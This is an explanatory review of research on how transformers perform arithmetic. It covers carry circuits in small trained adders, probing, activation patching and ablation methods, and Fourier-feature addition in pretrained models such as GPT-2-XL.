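# How transformers do arithmetic: carries, running sums and the bag of heuristics

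## Carries, running sums and the tools for finding them inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models are transformers. Transformers can learn to add and multiply without a programmer supplying a rule for carrying, some from arithmetic problems alone and others as a by-product of training on ordinary text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's activations and weights to find out how it arrives at its output, including what rule for carrying, if any, it has learned.

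Arithmetic suits this research because people know exactly which intermediate quantities a correct procedure produces. Somebody who adds on paper carries a 1 from one column to the next. If a transformer runs a similar procedure, something inside it should correspond to that 1, and researchers should be able to predict how changing it changes the answer. Right answers alone don't show that a network follows such a procedure, since it could have memorised them. Memorisation becomes implausible for longer numbers, because two five-digit operands make ten billion different questions (Quirke and Barez, 2023, *Understanding Addition In Transformers*), but that still leaves more than one possible method. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) traces carry circuits in small models trained on arithmetic, whereas Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without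 Algorithms*, attribute the answers of several large language models to a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that jointly favour the right number. Researchers therefore need to find out whether a network computes the intermediate quantities of a procedure and whether it uses them to get the answer.

### Column addition when the leading digit comes first

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses the example 147 + 255 = 402, which shows what a network has to keep track of. The column sum is the sum of the digits in one column before any carry, which is 4 + 5 = 9 in the tens column. The carry-in is the amount carried from the columns to the right, here 1. Adding them gives the running sum, 10. Its last digit, 0, goes into the answer, and the remaining digit, 1, is carried to the next column.

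| Column | Digits | Column sum | Carry-in | Running sum | Answer digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7, 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When two numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. A column whose digits sum to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so with random digits this happens in about one column in ten. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits sum to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on the units. Replacing 255 with 252 removes the carry from the units, and the answer becomes 399. Several columns in a row can sum to 9, as in 445 + 555 = 1000, where the leading 1 depends on the carry from 5 + 5 in the units column.

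People adding on paper start at the units, so they know each carry before they need it. Language models write from left to right, and if they write numbers in the usual order, they start with the leading digit. To write 402, the model has to choose the 4 before it has written the tens or the units, which means it must already have accounted for every carry that affects the 4. Quirke and Barez conclude that such a model cannot add in the order people do.

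A model can still use carries without working from right to left. One correct rule starts at the leading column and finds the nearest column to its right whose digits do not sum to 9. If that column sums to 10 or more, a carry arrives at the leading column. If it sums to 8 or less, or if every column to the right sums to 9, no carry arrives. A network needs the information in the lower columns, but it can in principle collect it in any order, or all at once. Failing to find a right-to-left sweep inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no carries.

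Researchers sometimes remove the difficulty by training models on numbers written in reverse, units first, so that each answer digit depends only on columns the model has already processed.

Multiplication uses the same quantities, except that each column adds up products of digits. Number the digits of the two operands from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$; the answer digits are $c_k$. In the notation of Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the whole calculation is

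$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10}\right\rfloor,\qquad r_{-1}=0.$$

Here $s_k$ is the column sum, $r_{k-1}$ the carry-in, $\hat c_k$ the running sum and $r_k$ the next carry. With $s_k=a_k+b_k$, the same formula describes addition. In multiplication, carries can be much larger than 1, and digit $c_k$ depends on every product $a_ib_j$ with $i+j\le k$. The running sum $\hat c_k$ is enough to compute both the answer digit and the next carry, so it is an obvious quantity to look for inside a network.

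### What happens between the question and the answer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, entries from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position, as it changes across layers, is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additivity as central because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of single components.

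A transformer layer has two parts, the attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Only the attention heads move information from one token position to another. In "147 + 255 =", the position of the equals sign starts with no information about either operand, so attention has to bring it there. The MLP then works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons activates for some inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of the activation. To add two numbers, the model needs attention to bring the operands to one position and usually the MLP to combine them.

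After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token. The logit lens is a way to look inside the network with little compute, by applying the same matrix to the residual stream of an intermediate layer. If the lens ranks 402 first halfway through the layers on "147 + 255 =", the answer is already present at that depth in a form that the output stage can read. Barez and colleagues warn that intermediate layers may store information in some other form, which the lens will garble or miss. The lens is also better for finding answers than carries, since a network doesn't need to store a carry as a token that it is about to output.

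### Numbers as one token or as several

How a model splits numbers into tokens changes the problem considerably. Some models read and write every digit separately, so "147 + 255 =" is eight tokens and the answer takes three steps (4, 0, 2). Others have a token for each short number, so the question is four tokens and the answer is one, 402. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, put Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 among the digit-by-digit models, and Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 among those with single-token numbers. Tokenization can also change within a model family. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models used single digits, while newer ones have a token for every number of one to three digits, as do OpenAI's recent open models.

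A model with single-token numbers never receives separate digits. The token 147 is one vocabulary entry, and nothing in its form marks it as closer to 148 than to the word "cat". The model would have to learn from its training data that 147 has a 4 in the tens place before it could add column by column. There is therefore much less reason to expect the schoolbook procedure in Llama 3 than in Gemma 2.

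Models also differ in how they output numbers. A model that prints 402 as one token must work out all three digits, including any carries, in a single pass. One that prints a digit at a time gets a new pass for each digit and can use the digits it has already written. But if it writes the leading digit first, it must start with the digit that can depend on carries from all the others. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found only 11 that reported how the tested models split numbers into tokens, which is a reason for care when one study finds carries and another does not.

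### Probes

A probe is a small model, often a single linear map, trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. To look for the carry into the hundreds column, a researcher could run the network on thousands of sums, save the residual stream at the equals sign for each, and label each sum with its carry, which is 1 for 147 + 255 and 0 for 147 + 252. If a probe trained on this data labels new sums correctly, the saved vectors contain the carry in some form.

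Baeumel and colleagues used probes to test the argument about writing order. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, some with the units first and some with the leading digit first, and probed at the equals sign for answer digits that the model had yet to write. Chance is 0.10. With the units first, a linear probe on the last layer of a digit-token model recovered the second answer digit with an accuracy of 0.11, in other words not at all; with the leading digit first, the figure was 0.29. In a variant that read whole numbers and wrote digits, it rose from 0.12 to 0.69. Training rewards a model at each step only for the digit due at that step, so the extra information is there because the leading digit cannot be right without it. (These probes looked for the next digit and not for the carry itself, and a network could hold the carry while leaving the digit open.)

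Probes can produce both false positives and false negatives. A probe with enough capacity may compute a carry from a vector that holds only the raw digits, even if the network never computed it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that will do, plus a control probe trained on random labels. This helps only up to a point with carries, because even a linear probe can sometimes compute them. For example, the hundreds column of 147 + 255 receives a carry because 47 + 55 is at least 100. A linear probe can test this by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, if the vector encodes the operands' values in a suitable form.

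A successful probe shows that a quantity can be recovered from the activations. To show that the network uses the quantity, a researcher has to intervene on the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

The information a probe can read from a network's activations is not always the information the network uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes work in which erasing a property that probes had recovered well did not necessarily reduce the network's performance on its original task by much. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, replacing them flipped the prediction, although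 probes recovered little about the count.

### Interventions

Activation patching is the most informative intervention here. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves an activation, and inserts it while the network processes a different input. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) picked out a group of MLP neurons in Llama 3 that seemed to handle the units digit, saved the group's activations on 261 + 512 = 773, and inserted them into 347 + 231 = 578. The model then answered 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773. Since 573 is the answer to neither sum, a general disturbance is unlikely to have produced it.

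The example is one of the successes, however. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the units patch for addition produced the intended hybrid answer on 51% of 200 pairs, and the tens patch did so on 33%. The main experiments also left out every sum with a carry, so they test digit-by-digit processing, not carrying. To test carrying, one could take the activation that supposedly holds the carry into the hundreds from 147 + 252 and insert it into 147 + 255. If the network uses it as a carry, the answer should change from 402 to 302.

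The direction of a patch also affects what it shows. Inserting an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while inserting a corrupted activation into a normal run shows which are necessary for it (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

Ablation is a cruder method that sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model performs. Averaging usually disrupts the model less, since it removes what is specific to the current sum but leaves the activation at a typical size. Quirke and Barez did this to the three attention heads of a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. On questions without carries, averaging out the third head raised the loss, a penalty for giving the right digit a low probability, from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to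 either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. A model that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3. The third head clearly matters for adding digits, but ablation does not show what information a component holds. A component whose removal does no harm may also still contribute, because another may hold the same information.

Faithfulness turns ablation around. The researcher keeps a chosen set of components, a circuit, ablates everything else, and asks how much of the full model's performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance by the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit of any token, which is 1 whenever the right answer ranks first. Writing $NL$ for this ratio, $c$ for the circuit, $M$ for the full model and $\emptyset$ for the model with everything ablated, they define

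$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that on "226 − 68 =" the full model scores 1, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 0.98. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues also report an average of 0.96 for their circuit in Llama 3 across the four basic operations. They read it as 96% of the model's performance, which is fair on their definition, but it is not 96% accuracy, because on any prompt where the circuit scores below 1, some wrong token has outranked the right one. A circuit can be highly faithful whether it works by carries, heuristics or a stored table, because faithfulness measures only how much of the answer the chosen components can produce.

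## Small transformers trained to add: where the carry is computed

Quirke and Barez trained their one-layer adder on 1.8 million five-digit questions, with one token per digit and the answer written leading digit first. They found that it splits the sum into parallel streams, one for each digit of the answer. During training, the loss for each answer digit falls along its own curve. After training, ablating all the attention heads at one token position mostly causes errors in a single answer digit. When they ablated the position that prepares the second answer digit, 97 of the questions the model got wrong had only that digit wrong, and the next most common pattern of errors occurred 7 times.

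Each stream is short. The model makes almost no use of anything it computes before the equals sign, since ablating the eleven earlier positions hardly changes the loss. From there it takes one step per answer digit. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the three heads attend to three neighbouring columns, the digit's own column and the two to its right. Write $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. In the notation of the previous section, Quirke and Barez conclude that the model computes

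$$c_k=\bigl(s_k+\mathbf{1}\{s_{k-1}\ge 10\}+\mathbf{1}\{s_{k-1}=9\}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_{k-2}\ge 10\}\bigr)\bmod 10.$$

Some parts of this rule have stronger evidence than others. The ablations described earlier single out the head that reads the digit's own column. The other two heads affect the loss much less, which fits the rule because carries change fewer answers than column sums do. The paper proposes that the MLP then combines the heads' outputs by memorising 60 cases: ten possible last digits of the column sum, three states of the next column (carry, nine or neither) and two states of the column after that. It acknowledges that this step has not been proven experimentally. A second model with a different random seed, optimiser and answer format behaved the same way and had the same weakness.

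The rule fails when a carry must cross two or more consecutive columns whose digits sum to 9. In 147 + 255 the carry crosses one such column, and the rule correctly adds 1 to the hundreds digit. In 445 + 555 the carry must cross two, the tens and the hundreds, to reach the thousands. The rule computes the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens columns. Neither sums to 10 or more, so that digit is 0, and the rule's full answer is 0000 instead of 1000. Quirke and Barez found high loss on sums of this kind.

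### How rare a long carry is

With random digits, a column sums to 10 or more 45% of the time and is undecided 10% of the time. The chance that a given column starts a carry and that the carry then crosses at least $m$ undecided columns is therefore

$$0.45\times 0.1^{m}.$$

The probability that a carry crosses undecided columns is 4.5% for one column, 0.45% for two and 0.045% for three. A carry that runs the whole length of a five-digit sum, as in 55555 + 44445 = 100000, must cross four. This happens in 0.0045% of random questions, or about 80 of 1.8 million random training questions.

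The three-column rule fails whenever a carry crosses two or more undecided columns. In a five-digit sum, such a carry can start in the units, tens or hundreds, so the rule should fail on 3 × 0.45% = 1.35% of random questions. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, later counted 12,621 wrong answers per million, or 1.26%, for a one-layer model of this design. If their test questions had random digits, the agreement is good evidence for the rule. An exact match would be unlikely, because the model has extra computation available for the two leading digits, and Quirke and Barez did not work out how the model uses it.

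So a model can be right almost 99% of the time with no method for long carries. Quirke and Barez had already raised the frequency of long carries in the training data, and the model still failed on them, so the problem doesn't seem to be a shortage of examples. Quirke and colleagues also added more long carries when training one-layer models, which made training faster but didn't reduce the loss or improve accuracy. Increasing the number of heads from three to four or five didn't help, and neither did using two layers with only two heads. The smallest model that worked had two layers and three heads.

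### A carry value with three states

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, the current version of the study by Quirke and colleagues, covers 46 models for numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Nearly all have two or three layers. Sixteen only add, seven only subtract and 23 do both, and the training data again contains extra long carries. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors per million questions on each operation they had learned. None of the 29 handles more than 13 digits. The two-layer adders for 5 to 13 digits made at most 3 errors per million, the 14-digit adder made 199, and the 15-digit adder made 10 after longer training.

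The authors explain this accuracy with two quantities. The first, $ST_k$, classifies a single column:

$$ST_k=\begin{cases}\text{carry} & s_k\ge 10\\ \text{undecided} & s_k=9\\ \text{no carry} & s_k\le 8.\end{cases}$$

The resolved carry, $SV_k$, takes the lower columns into account:

$$SV_k=\begin{cases}1 & ST_k=\text{carry, or } ST_k=\text{undecided and } SV_{k-1}=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad SV_{-1}=0.$$

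$SV_k$ equals the carry $r_k$ in schoolbook addition, and the answer digit is $(s_k+SV_{k-1})\bmod 10$. The two methods differ in when each part can be computed. $ST_k$ depends on only one pair of digits, so the model can compute it as soon as it has read the second number's digit in that column, before it reads that number's lower digits. Once it has read the units digit, it can combine the stored values to get every carry before it writes the first digit of the answer.

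The models always write one digit more than the operands have, so the answer to 147 + 255 is 0402. The algorithm runs like this:

| Token the model reads | What it can compute | Digit it writes next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (hundreds of 255) | 1 + 2 = 3, so $ST_2$ = no carry | none |
| 5 (tens) | 4 + 5 = 9, so $ST_1$ = undecided | none |
| 5 (units) | 7 + 5 = 12, so $ST_0$ = carry; hence $SV_0=1$ and $SV_1=1$ | none |
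| = | $SV_2=0$, because the hundreds column sums to only 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 + $SV_1$ = 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 + $SV_0$ = 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 12 | 2 |

If 252 replaces 255, the units sum to 9. No column to their right can supply a carry, so $SV_0=0$. The undecided tens column then doesn't carry either, and the answer is 0399.

The trained models are messier than the table. A sample six-digit adder computes the $ST$ values at successive tokens in a nearly random order, and computes one of them twice. It also computes the plain one-column carry, which is 1 whenever the two digits sum to 10 or more, although the algorithm doesn't need this carry once $SV$ has been computed.

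### What the ablations and patches support

To connect the algorithm to the network, Quirke and colleagues study individual nodes, each of which is one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. They ablate each node by replacing its output with an average, then record which answer digits go wrong and on which kinds of question. They also check which digits each head attends to. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to test whether a node's outputs fall into two or three groups. By these tests, the five-digit model uses 36 nodes and the one-layer model uses 21. Unlike the one-layer model, the five-digit model starts computing carries before the second number ends.

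Ablations show that two heads at each answer position compute the column sums together. For $ST$, the outputs of nine combinations of node and answer digit fell into clear clusters that match the three states. The strongest ablation evidence for the resolved carry comes from a head at the last digit of the question, where the algorithm places $SV_1$, the carry into the hundreds. That carry can affect only the answer digits from the hundreds upwards, and ablating the head harmed only those four of the six answer digits.

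This evidence is still indirect, because quantities other than $SV_1$ might have the same pattern of dependence. Quirke and colleagues had no tool for the MLPs like the one they used on the heads, and they "posit" that the MLPs combine the columns. In at least two nodes they could not tell whether the output had two states or three, and they note that slightly altered versions of the algorithm would also fit. They arrived at the algorithm after two earlier hypotheses failed. They ran it as a Python program on a million sums without an error, which shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the network follows it. Their maps of each adder, made by automatic search, show the locations of the column sums, the plain carries and $ST$, but not $SV$.

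The revised version adds activation patching of the resolved carry in four of the 46 models. In the five-digit example, patching individual heads confirmed parts of the calculation. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs $SV_1$, which it already has from the last digit of the question and could copy. Unexpectedly, a head at the later position instead computes a new carry from the two tens digits, and the model uses $SV_1$ only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learned the one-column carry early, which gave it about 90% accuracy, and later learned that $SV_1$ contained extra information.

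They also tested whether the nodes on their map were sufficient by destroying everything else. The mapped nodes were enough for addition. In models that both add and subtract, subtraction performance fell, which they traced to the loss of redundant heads in the last layer that deliver borrows. Restoring a small group of those heads recovered the lost performance.

Models trained on both addition and subtraction give some further support to the idea that carry circuits are real units, since training reuses them. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained adder into a larger untrained model, then trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one such model, 42 of the 48 inserted nodes still served addition, 40 served subtractions with a positive result and 29 served those with a negative one. Like addition, subtraction needs a value with three states, since a column whose two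 digits are equal passes on a borrow only if it receives one. Nodes that had computed only carries came to compute borrows too. The researchers think a head outputs the results for addition and both kinds of subtraction together, and that later components select the one that matches the operator and the sign.

### Kruthoff's division of labour between layers

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, located the carry in a simpler setting. Most of his models are encoder-only, meaning that every position can attend to every other. They produce all digits of the answer at the same time, so the order in which digits are written doesn't matter. He trained on a random 30% of the 500,500 three-digit sums with a result below 1,000, without adding extra examples of long carries. All six of his two-layer models reached perfect accuracy. The one-layer models did not, and their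 activations did not separate sums by whether a column needed a carry.

In the two-layer models, attention in the first layer brings the two digits of a column together. After the first MLP, the activations fall into three groups, for sums of 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. These are the three states of $ST$, in a different architecture. In the second layer, attention brings in information from the column to the right, and the activations then group by whether the answer digit needs a carry.

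To see what each part contributes, Kruthoff set components to zero and counted how many wrong digits were off by exactly one. One attention head in the second layer always mattered more than the other, and he calls it the decision head. Without it, digits that need a carry still came out right. But in sums with no carries at all, the hundreds digit was right in only 52% of cases and one too high in the remaining 48%, and the tens digit was right in 31% and one too high in 69%. The head's main effect is evidently to prevent carries that don't belong. (These are averages over six runs that differed a lot, with a variation of about 0.38.)

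Removing the final MLP had the opposite effect. On sums like 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9 and a carry from the ones column passes through to the hundreds, the tens digit was always one too low and the hundreds digit was one too low in 88% of cases. The typical answer to 147 + 255 would then be 392, the result of adding each column without carrying. Digits that needed no carry were still correct in at least 89% of cases. So the second layer's attention determines where a carry is needed, and the MLP adds it.

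He also found about 86 neurons in that MLP whose removal stopped the model from carrying. This is not very surprising, because he had selected neurons that respond more strongly to sums with carries. It is more informative that removing them left all other digits intact and that adding 1 corrected every wrong digit. But 86 is about two thirds of the layer's 128 neurons, too many to call a small carry module.

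The pattern held in most variations, though somewhat less clearly. Decoder-only models, which write one digit after another as a language model does, showed the same division of work, as did a model for four-digit sums. In three-layer models no single decision head stood out, and the work seemed to be spread over the attention of two layers. In some settings, ablating the whole final MLP damaged all sums, so Kruthoff had to isolate the carry neurons to see the effect.

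His result and the one from Quirke and colleagues agree that a two-layer transformer first classifies each column and then works out which answer digits need a carry, but they differ on where the second step happens. The five-digit adder starts resolving carries at the digits of the question, since it must have them ready when it reaches the equals sign. The encoder-only models resolve them at the output positions. These models add only three digits and don't write the answer digits in sequence, so there is less reason to start early.

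### The evidence for 7B language models

Kruthoff then looked for the same structure in three language models with 7 billion parameters: Alpaca, Llemma (a model trained for mathematics) and Zephyr. He gave each 1,000 four-digit sums.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without two key heads |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 33% | 17% |
| Llemma 7B | 87% | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | 85% | 34% or 35%, depending on the pair |

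Each model has many heads in which digits attend to other digits in the same column, as in the small models, and the ablated heads are of this kind. In Llemma, the activations at some positions first group by whether the column sum reaches 10 and later by whether the column needs a carry, a shift most visible in layer 25. Carrying errors made up 64% of Llemma's mistakes and 74% of Zephyr's.

Kruthoff calls this "suggestive evidence" and writes that a modular carry procedure is "perhaps also present" in large models. He had already said that a fully interpretable implementation is unlikely. His caution seems right, because the ablated heads bring the operands together, and removing them would impair any method of addition. The grouping in Llemma is a correlation, and he did not intervene on it to see whether the answer changed. Even if these models do have a carry procedure, it may be only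 partial, since Baeumel and colleagues found that pretrained models use a lookahead of just one column.

### Special training data and longer numbers

Whether small transformers need specially built data to learn clean carries depends on the length of the numbers. Kruthoff's models learned to carry from random sums, but the numbers were short enough that random sampling gave him more than enough examples of the hardest case. In three-digit sums with a result below 1,000, a carry can cross at most one undecided column, meaning one whose digits sum to 9 and which therefore carries only if it receives a carry. This happens in about 4% of such sums, or some 6,000 of his training examples. In the sums for his four-digit model, a carry can cross two undecided columns, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

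Quirke and colleagues trained a ten-digit adder on roughly 2.6 million questions. Among that many questions with random digits, a carry through seven or more undecided columns would be expected less than once. The model must have learned such carries either from the examples added to enrich the training data or by generalising from shorter carries, and we can't tell which. Quirke and colleagues credit the added examples with lowering the loss. It would be useful to test how a two-layer, ten-digit model handles long carries after training on random digits only.

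Testing has the same difficulty. A ten-digit adder that failed on every carry through six or more undecided columns would make fewer than two errors per million random questions, a score similar to those of the best models in the study. Quirke and colleagues wrote validation questions by hand to cover the rare cases, and these are a better test of long carries than the error rate.

Transformers commonly fail on numbers longer than those in training, according to Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. Kruthoff's models do too. Those he trained on three-digit sums got 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right, and he concedes in a footnote that "algorithm" is strictly speaking too strong a word for what they have learned. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the 150,150 training examples raised six-digit accuracy to 93%, which he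 takes to mean that the model extends the procedure it already had. His ablations complicate that reading, because removing the final MLP in the new model no longer removed the carries. It lowered accuracy on nearly everything except the carrying sums in the top three places, and the carrying was spread over several components. In decoder-only models, 500 added examples raised six-digit accuracy to only 59% and lowered accuracy on three-digit sums.

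Changing the architecture can improve results. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* adds to each digit a vector that encodes the digit's position within its number. Models trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits reach up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. This is limited evidence that they can follow long carries. If the test sums have random digits, a model that could follow a carry through at most three consecutive columns whose digits sum to 9 would still get about 99.6% of them right.

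## Fourier features in pretrained models that add

Small adders such as Kruthoff's read one digit per token, so their input is already split into columns. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a single token for every whole number up to 520, so it can read 15 + 93 and answer 108 without reading or writing separate digits. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, argue that pretrained models like this add with waves instead of columns. Some waves determine the last digit of the answer and others its approximate size, and together they identify the answer.

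### Three fast waves and a rough size

A Fourier feature is a part of a number's representation that repeats with a fixed period $T$. For a number $n$ it consists of two values,

$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\qquad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T},$$

which together give a point on a circle. Counting up by one moves the point by $1/T$ of a turn. With $T=10$ the circle works like a clock face with ten hours. The numbers 8, 18 and 108 share a point, so the feature gives the last digit and nothing else. With $T=2$ it gives only whether the number is even, and with $T=5$ only the remainder after division by 5. A period of 520 separates all the numbers from 0 to 519, but neighbours are then less than one degree apart, and a small error is enough to confuse them. (Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles, which is the idea behind the Clock algorithm.)

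The same waves can describe a model's output. Before it answers, the model gives every number a score, and the scores plotted along the number line can be split into waves. Suppose, as a simplification, that for 15 + 93 it scores each candidate $n$ with three equally strong waves that peak at the right answer:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{2}+\cos\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{5}+\cos\frac{2\pi(n-108)}{10}.$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Sum |
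|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 106 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 112 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.50 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The model can place these peaks without first computing the answer. Two odd numbers add to an even one, the remainders 0 and 3 after division by 5 add to 3, and the last digits 5 and 3 add to 8. The waves of period 2 and 5 are enough to determine the last digit, but the wave of period 10 widens the gap between the correct digit and the next best one from 0.69 to 2.5.

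Every number that ends in 8 is now tied. A slow wave breaks the tie, even if the position of its peak is quite inaccurate. If the peak lies anywhere between 103 and 113, then 108 is nearer to it than 98 or 118, so 108 gets the higher score.

Column addition of 15 and 93 carries a 1 from the tens to the hundreds. Adding with Fourier features doesn't require this carry, because the high-frequency features give the last digit and the low-frequency features give an estimate of about 108, which already includes the hundreds.

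### Filtering the waves out of GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 27,400 questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with operands up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of the held-out questions correctly.

They first applied the logit lens to every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the lens's prediction is rarely the exact answer but often within 10 of it, and the later layers correct the remaining error. A model that looked up a stored answer would more likely produce it in one step, as GPT-style models do when a single MLP layer maps a country to its capital.

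The researchers then applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. On 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 raises the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 and 10. Over the whole test set, the strongest fast waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5 steps, so it also marks the remainder after division by 5. The MLPs, unlike the attention layers, also produce strong slow waves. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five strongest waves in the final scores already peaks at 108.

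Waves of different periods carry different information about the answer. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 2 in every layer's output, the model's answers had the correct parity in 99.59% of cases. When they kept only the wave of period 520, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct one.

In the main experiment they removed all the slow waves or all the fast ones, with the boundary at a period of 10.4, so that period 10 counts as fast. The filter replaces a layer's output with the nearest vector that adds none of the unwanted waves to the scores. These are the accuracies on the test questions:

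| Layers filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors are of the kind the example would lead one to expect. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model is off by 10, 50 or 100 and still gets the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it is off by less than 6, so the size is right and the last digit is wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly settles its last digit. (One sentence in the paper's section 3.3 has the fast and slow waves the wrong way round, but the rest of the paper agrees with the table.)

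The attention layers and MLPs don't divide the work as cleanly as that summary suggests. Removing the slow waves from attention barely lowers accuracy while the MLPs keep theirs, but lowers it from 35.9% to 5.9% once the MLPs have lost theirs, so the attention layers hold some information about size. Similarly, removing the MLPs' fast waves as well as attention's lowers accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%. Filtering also reveals little about how the model produces the waves from the operands. For example, it shows that the model needs a wave that peaks at even numbers, but not how the model determines from 15 and 93 that the answer is even.

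### What pretraining contributes

GPT-2-XL's embeddings, the vectors the model starts with for each token, contain waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 across the number tokens before the model does any arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns in the embeddings of other pretrained models.

They also trained a GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same addition questions, for 500 passes through the data instead of 50. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and all its answers were within 2 of the right one. Neither its embeddings nor its layer outputs had the fast waves. It had evidently learned to estimate size very precisely, without a separate check on the last digit.

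GPT-2-small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, did much worse when trained from scratch, reaching only 53.95% accuracy. When it started with frozen pretrained embeddings and random values for every other weight, it reached 100% on each of five random seeds and learned faster. This is strong evidence that pretrained embeddings help with addition, but weaker evidence that the waves are the reason, because the embeddings also contain everything else the model learned about numbers in pretraining. Filtering the fast waves out of the embeddings before freezing them would have separated the effect of the waves from the effect of the rest.

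### Models without fine-tuning

GPT-2-XL may have acquired its method during fine-tuning, and if so, the experiments on it would reveal little about how ordinary language models add. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, without fine-tuning. They put four worked examples in the prompt instead. In both models, the outputs of the last 15 layers again contained outlying waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the models got a sum wrong, the error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2.

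This answers only part of the objection, because the researchers did not filter either model. The strength of a wave doesn't show whether it peaks at the right answer or whether the model would fail without it. The errors are ambiguous as well. An answer can be off by a multiple of 10 because the last digit is right and the estimate of size is wrong, or because a column method dropped a carry, as in 147 + 255 = 392. The same ambiguity applies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose errors were mostly multiples of 10, and to PaLM-2, where 87% were. The researchers could not look inside these three models, and they only hypothesize that the models use Fourier features.

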